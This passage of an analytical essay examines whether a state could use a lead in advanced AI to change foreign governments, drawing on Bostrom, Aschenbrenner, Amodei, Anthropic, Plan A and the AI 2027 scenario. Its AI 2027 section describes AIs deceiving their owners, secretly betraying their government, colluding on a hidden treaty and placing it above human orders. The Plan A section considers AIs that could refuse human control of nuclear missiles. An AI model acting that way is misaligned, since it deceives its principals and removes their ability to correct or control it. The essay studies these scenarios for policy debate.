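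It is also unclear who would decide whether the new government was fair. The state with the advantage would be judging its own case, and others might not believe it even if it was sincere. Bostrom recounts that Ronald Reagan offered in 1986 to share American missile defences with the Soviet Union. Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a trick, because the Americans would not even share their technology for milking cows. This mistrust was enough to end the idea, whether or not Reagan meant it.

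The best reply is that requiring every government's approval would set the standard too high, since it would have let Stalin block any arrangement, however fair. A group of states could make the judgement instead of a single state. The Forethought note argues that the first project to build advanced AI could become a de facto world government, and it favours having a coalition of democracies run the project. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, the note argues, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion adds only about one more. The note also raises the concern that including every country would make authoritarian rule more likely. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of respondents approved of government by a strong leader or by the military, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the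 project.

A coalition would be far more representative than a dictator by this arithmetic, but it might still treat the billions of people outside it unfairly. The author recognizes this problem and wants outsiders to receive large benefits and credible assurances that the coalition will respect their sovereignty.

If the judgement turned out to be wrong, no power outside a permanent singleton could correct it. The Forethought note suggests a time limit, with a binding agreement to renegotiate after some years, like the one between the countries in the satellite consortium Intelsat. This could work if the members remained able to restrain one another. A single state with a decisive advantage could ignore the deadline, because nobody could enforce it.

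A better reply is that leaving the world divided could also be irreversible, if an arms race ended in extinction. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) suggest that policymakers might prefer ways of developing AI that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage. If there was a substantial risk of such a catastrophe, the actor could use its advantage, if necessary, to stabilize the world, for example by putting a dangerous technology under central control or monitoring it closely enough to stop anyone from using it for destruction. They offer this as one option and try to stay neutral between moral views. Their reasoning would not justify a permanent world government if monitoring was enough, and a state could monitor laboratories everywhere without changing any country's government.

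### The common good principle and Bostrom's later proposal

Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposes a norm that would limit what a state could do with its lead. Under his common good principle, people should develop superintelligence only to benefit all of humanity, guided by widely shared ethical ideals. He argues that fairness requires everyone on Earth to share the gains, since everyone would bear the risk.

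In a note, Bostrom adds that the principle does not allow a developer to substitute its own moral intuitions for those of the wider moral community. This counts against a state imposing its own constitution on others because it is sure that would be best for everyone. The state would have to appeal to ideals that people elsewhere share, presumably including national self-government. But the principle would not rule out removing a government that nearly everyone, including its own people, regarded as monstrous.

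Bostrom expected the principle to begin as a voluntary commitment and perhaps later become law. He gave the example of an agreement that if a single state's economy ever exceeded 90% of world output, everyone would share the excess equally. Such an agreement would spread wealth without redistributing power. He was also wary of control by one government, which might let a single nation monopolize the gains. He thought that would be worse than a project run by altruists who answered to nobody but shared the benefits with everyone. He noted that countries could also build superintelligence together and refuse to let the project become a world government.

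In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposed that one or more companies develop advanced AI under government regulation, sell shares to people and governments around the world, including rival powers, and have strong legal protection against seizure by the host state. He argued partly against a nationalized American project. He calculated that such a project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population even if every American had an equal say in it, and he doubted that it would necessarily remain under democratic control. As an extra safeguard, several countries could hold cryptographic keys that let them jointly shut down the data centres if the United States broke its promises.

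If the plan worked, one state would find it harder to reach the position Bostrom described in 2014, in which it alone controls superintelligence and everyone else is at its mercy. But the host government would have an army, unlike the shareholders. Bostrom concedes that the United States might restrict sales of the best AI, in which case owning shares would not guarantee rivals their strategic position. He also says he does not put the model forward with very high conviction. He meant it mainly for the period before full superintelligence and left open how to govern the world after that.

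## Later arguments for and against using an AI lead to change foreign governments

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom did not say which state might use a decisive strategic advantage, or against whom. Since 2024, most writers on the question have had the United States and China in mind. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, "decisive strategic advantage" became a popular term in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release, where it meant that whoever first built AI with general human abilities would seize lasting dominance. That version omits Bostrom's distinction between having the advantage and using it.

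The mildest use of an AI lead is to deter other states from attacking. The leading state could also contain a hostile government, offer it benefits in exchange for reform, undermine it from within, or overthrow it. Only overthrow is always regime change, though offering benefits or undermining the government can also bring it about.

### A promise of non-interference

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the United States and its allies must build superintelligence before China does. His chapter on the race uses the phrase "decisive military advantage" for an idea similar to Bostrom's, though it does not mention him. He expects that the leading country could destroy even a rival's nuclear deterrent, using better sensors to find submarines, tiny drones to sabotage launchers, and robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for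 every missile.

His main historical example is the Gulf War. A coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years won the ground war in 100 hours, and the coalition had 292 deaths while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000. He reasons that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. The war shows how a technological lead wins battles, but it doesn't show how one changes governments, since Iraq had no nuclear weapons and Saddam Hussein stayed in office for another twelve years.

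Aschenbrenner proposes deterring and containing China, not changing its government. Once it was clear that the United States would win the AI race, he would have it offer its adversaries a deal. The United States would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so prefers a system that allows competition and can correct its errors. The same reasoning is an argument against imposing one form of government on everyone.

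The weak point is the timing, because China would receive the guarantee only after losing the power to enforce it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging states regularly ended up fighting. The study of the game concluded that such a state would probably feel justified in attacking if no earlier treaty protected other states' autonomy. A guarantee of non-interference would therefore do more to prevent a war if the United States gave it early, while breaking it would still harm the United States.

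### The entente strategy and its interpreters

The entente strategy, which Dario Amodei set out in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), requires more of other countries. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for powerful AI, build it quickly, and deny its adversaries chips and chip-making equipment. It would use this lead to seek "robust military superiority". It would also offer the benefits of AI to a growing number of countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy, until its worst adversaries were so isolated that they would be better off taking the same offer.

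Amodei does not make clear what an autocracy would have to give up. He writes that adversaries would take "the same bargain as the rest of the world", which suggests that they too would have to support the promotion of democracy. But he then describes the bargain as giving up competition with democracies, which a dictatorship could do while remaining a dictatorship. The coalition could therefore be asking for political reform or only for peace.

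Corr (2025), in *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, welcomes the plan to use AI to bring democracy to China. Beijing would first receive AI-enhanced goods and services if it ended its aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and better-informed citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr adds that the coalition could buy such reforms directly, which he thinks would not be "much more of an ask".

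If Chinese citizens brought about the change themselves, it would be regime change only in a loose sense, though an outside power would have set out to make it possible. Amodei himself gives a reason to doubt that it would work when he recalls that American policymakers once wrongly expected free trade to liberalize China. AI would be a much larger inducement, but a government that expects reform to end its rule may refuse a benefit of any size. Beijing also has less reason to accept Corr's first stage if it knows about the second.

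Amodei goes further in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). He thinks democracies should use AI to resist autocracies, and he gives high priority to empowering the democracies' intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He does not call for overthrow or say what the services should disrupt, so the phrase could cover anything from disabling a surveillance network to organizing a coup. In the same passage he says that a coalition with an advantage in AI could contain autocracies and limit their abuses, which assumes that some autocracies would remain.

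He also mentions a "stronger version" of his position, in which autocracy becomes as unworkable after powerful AI as feudalism did after the industrial revolution. He presents this as a possible view and does not say who would end autocracy. Anyone who held this view would find it hard to offer Aschenbrenner's guarantee sincerely.

Amodei has another reason to care how other countries are governed. He warns that even if several powers had equally strong AI and none could conquer the rest, each could use it to repress its own people so thoroughly that they could never rebel. A balance of power would therefore not protect people from their own governments.

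Yet he also fears the power he wants democracies to have. He writes that if one country's military controlled such AI and nobody else had its equal, a war would be like one between humans and mice, and the outcome could be a global totalitarian dictatorship. He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, and second about democracies that are competitive in AI. He says democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

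Bostrom's imagined propaganda campaign, which persuades the world to disarm, would probably fail this test. Amodei counts the same ability among the tools of autocracy, and fears that propaganda and surveillance alone might be enough to take over countries, with no clear moment when a nuclear threat would make sense. He would treat some uses of powerful AI for mass propaganda as crimes against humanity, but doesn't say whether a democracy's campaign against a foreign dictator could be one. Sending accurate news past a censor surely would not be, but a campaign able to brainwash most of a population seems just as bad whoever runs it. Intelligence services with orders to disrupt an autocracy from the inside would need to know which campaigns between these two extremes are acceptable.

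Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the company Amodei runs, is milder. Anthropic wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, mainly by tightening controls on chips. It expects the lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade. The paper does not propose subverting or replacing the Chinese government, which Washington would have to bargain with to use that leverage.

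Anthropic states only narrow limits, however. It says that it does not seek to undermine the interests or ingenuity of the Chinese people and that it hopes for peaceful relations between China and the world. It distinguishes the people from the Communist Party throughout, and it never promises that the Party's rule would be safe. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. But it wants a lead of one to two years, and Bostrom thought six months would be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in his example of a year-long takeoff. If he was right, the lead Anthropic wants could become such an advantage even if nobody sought one.

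### The coup in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (April 2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, describes an overthrow in some detail. In its "slowdown" ending, the leading American company stops to replace an AI that has been deceiving it, then rejoins the race. By mid-2028 the American AI, Safer-4, does what its owners want. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, only pretends to. The story then runs as follows:

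1. DeepCent-2 secretly offers to betray China in return for a share of the resources in space. For a few percent more, it would let the United States install a puppet government.
2. The two AIs draft a peace treaty for the public and a secret agreement between themselves. They design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce the secret terms ahead of any later orders, and chips that can run nothing else. The White House knows about the real agreement, but Beijing knows only about the public treaty.
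3. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread in China, and the government's own AI systems sabotage its attempt to suppress them.
4. A bloodless coup follows, with help from drones, and then democratic elections. Similar events take place in other countries. Countries join a highly federalized world government that carries the name of the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

The American lead in this story is modest. In early 2028 the best American AI speeds up research 200-fold and the best Chinese one 150-fold. China's government falls because it has unknowingly lost control of its AI. Regime change of this kind could happen without the overwhelming lead that Bostrom imagined, as long as the rival's AI was willing to change sides.

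The takeover meets Bostrom's condition of causing almost no death or damage, but does much worse on his other conditions. He required an intention to benefit everyone, but the committee that controls the American AI mostly avoids deciding whether "everyone" means all humans or just Americans. Safer-4 looks forward to colony worlds for "Americans and their allies".

The new order is not representative either. Chinese voters can choose their own government, which is a real gain, and a federal system might leave that government considerable power. But they have no equal say at the top, and it is uncertain whether Americans do. AI 2027 suggests that the committee might hand its power to Congress and the public, or might keep it indefinitely behind a democratic front. Even the committee may not be supreme, because Consensus-1 puts its treaty above any human order. In that case, the highest agency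 in this singleton would be an agreement that two AIs made and no voter has seen.

"AI 2027" presents the scenario as a forecast, not a recommendation, and does not endorse many of the actions in this ending. It adds that several companies, most notably Anthropic and OpenAI, seem to be aiming for something like it. That remark concerns the general plan of muddling through to superintelligence and does not claim that either company wants a coup in Beijing.

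### Could the race defeat its own purpose?

Katzke and Futerman grant Aschenbrenner and Amodei's main premises, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states understand this and act to survive. They argue that the same premises make the race extremely dangerous. A rival that expects to lose everything may attack first, which is also the reasoning behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An advantage this large would also probably require very rapid progress, leaving little time to work out how to control an AI that could defeat any army, including its owner's.

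Their third danger is the most relevant to regime change. The few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup at home far more likely. The United States might no longer be a democracy by the time it could bring democracy to other countries.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, replied directly to the entente strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argues that the strategy is against American interests whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, because if the United States and China race, "the only winners will be machines". His objection applies even if China would be better off as a democracy, because people who have lost control of their AI won't be able to choose any country's government. This objection depends heavily on how likely loss of control is, and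 Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

The advocates answer that holding back would leave the lead to an autocracy. Aschenbrenner calls the hope for a safety treaty fanciful, because a few months' lead could be decisive and either side could break out of the agreement. Amodei sees no alternative to arming democracies with AI. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this reasoning with a state that sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build it if the state does not. If the state considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. But an agreement that lowered the chance of China building it to below 10% would make restraint the better choice, even for a purely selfish state.

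They model the decision as a "trust dilemma", in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing.

The model can also be used to calculate how much trust is necessary, which Katzke and Futerman do not do. Let *p* be the probability that the other side holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better if *p* is above one in nine, or about 11%. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

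The dispute therefore depends largely on how good it would be to win alone. People who expect the winner to keep control of its AI and use it to free other countries will rate a lone victory highly, so hopes for regime change make the race harder to stop. China's leaders would presumably see the same outcome as the worst possible, and would need stronger assurance before holding back. *The Manhattan Trap* argues more convincingly against an all-out race to superintelligence than against export controls, and it accepts that the United States can pursue a general technological advantage without such a race.

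### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on July 9, is a recommendation, not a forecast. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a stricter agreement, in which a coalition led by the same two countries would halt dangerous advances until development could go ahead without catastrophic risk.

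In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander explains how the agreement would work. He wrote some of the plan's text but gives only his own opinion here. The two governments would control the supply of new AI chips, track down the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the chips. A country that secretly used the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a term Alexander uses without mentioning Bostrom.

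The countries would also have to limit differences in growth. If two economies started equal and one grew by 150% a year while the other grew by 100%, the first would be about nine times as large after ten years. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, report that Plan A would cap growth at one doubling a year. Each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked, without a single global regulator. If the agreement collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centres built under it, so that nobody could restart the race with far more computing power.

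Plan A would leave the Chinese government in place. For a critic like Amodei, this is its main drawback, because a balance between the two powers would do nothing for people living under the Party. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, also objects that it does not account for how AI could concentrate power further in the Chinese party-state. He points out that the Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its hold on power, and that official policy combines support for international AI safety with strong commitments to sovereignty. China might therefore welcome an agreement that protected it from American domination but still resist foreign inspectors in its data centres.

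According to Rodriguez and Cox, even Plan A's authors give it, or something like it, only a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. The timetable is also tight. In the same interview, Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will have fully automated AI research by the end of 2028, while Astral Codex Ten estimates that the inspection technology will take one to two years to get ready.

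The last stage of Plan A might create a singleton. Around 2040, once researchers were very certain that the AIs were aligned, meaning they reliably had the intended goals, governments would hand them what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer". An American president or a Chinese leader would still make everyday policy, but the AIs would control the nuclear missiles, could refuse to launch them, and would have the final say over anything that might break the agreement.

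If an American AI and a Chinese AI each controlled its own country's missiles and could come into conflict with the other, the world would remain multipolar. Alexander expects AIs with different values to settle their conflicts by bargaining. If those bargains bound everyone, the AIs together would probably count as one agency in Bostrom's broad sense. It also matters whether leaders could take the missiles back. The handover is meant to stop leaders from misusing them, and an AI that returned them on request would not be supreme but would do little to prevent misuse. If the handover worked as intended, the more likely result is a minimal singleton, which might never set a tax but could stop any government from overthrowing it.

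Such a singleton would have more consent behind it than the world government in *AI 2027*, because both leading powers would knowingly agree to it. The consent would still be incomplete. Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", included as a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, and Chinese citizens could not vote out the government that agreed on their behalf. Voters elsewhere would decide with the help of highly persuasive AI advisers. This resembles Bostrom's persuasion campaign, although under Plan A AI research would be open to inspection and people everywhere could consult competing AIs. Plan A's earlier stages are meant to be reversible, but if the handover was not, two governments would be deciding for every other country and every later generation.
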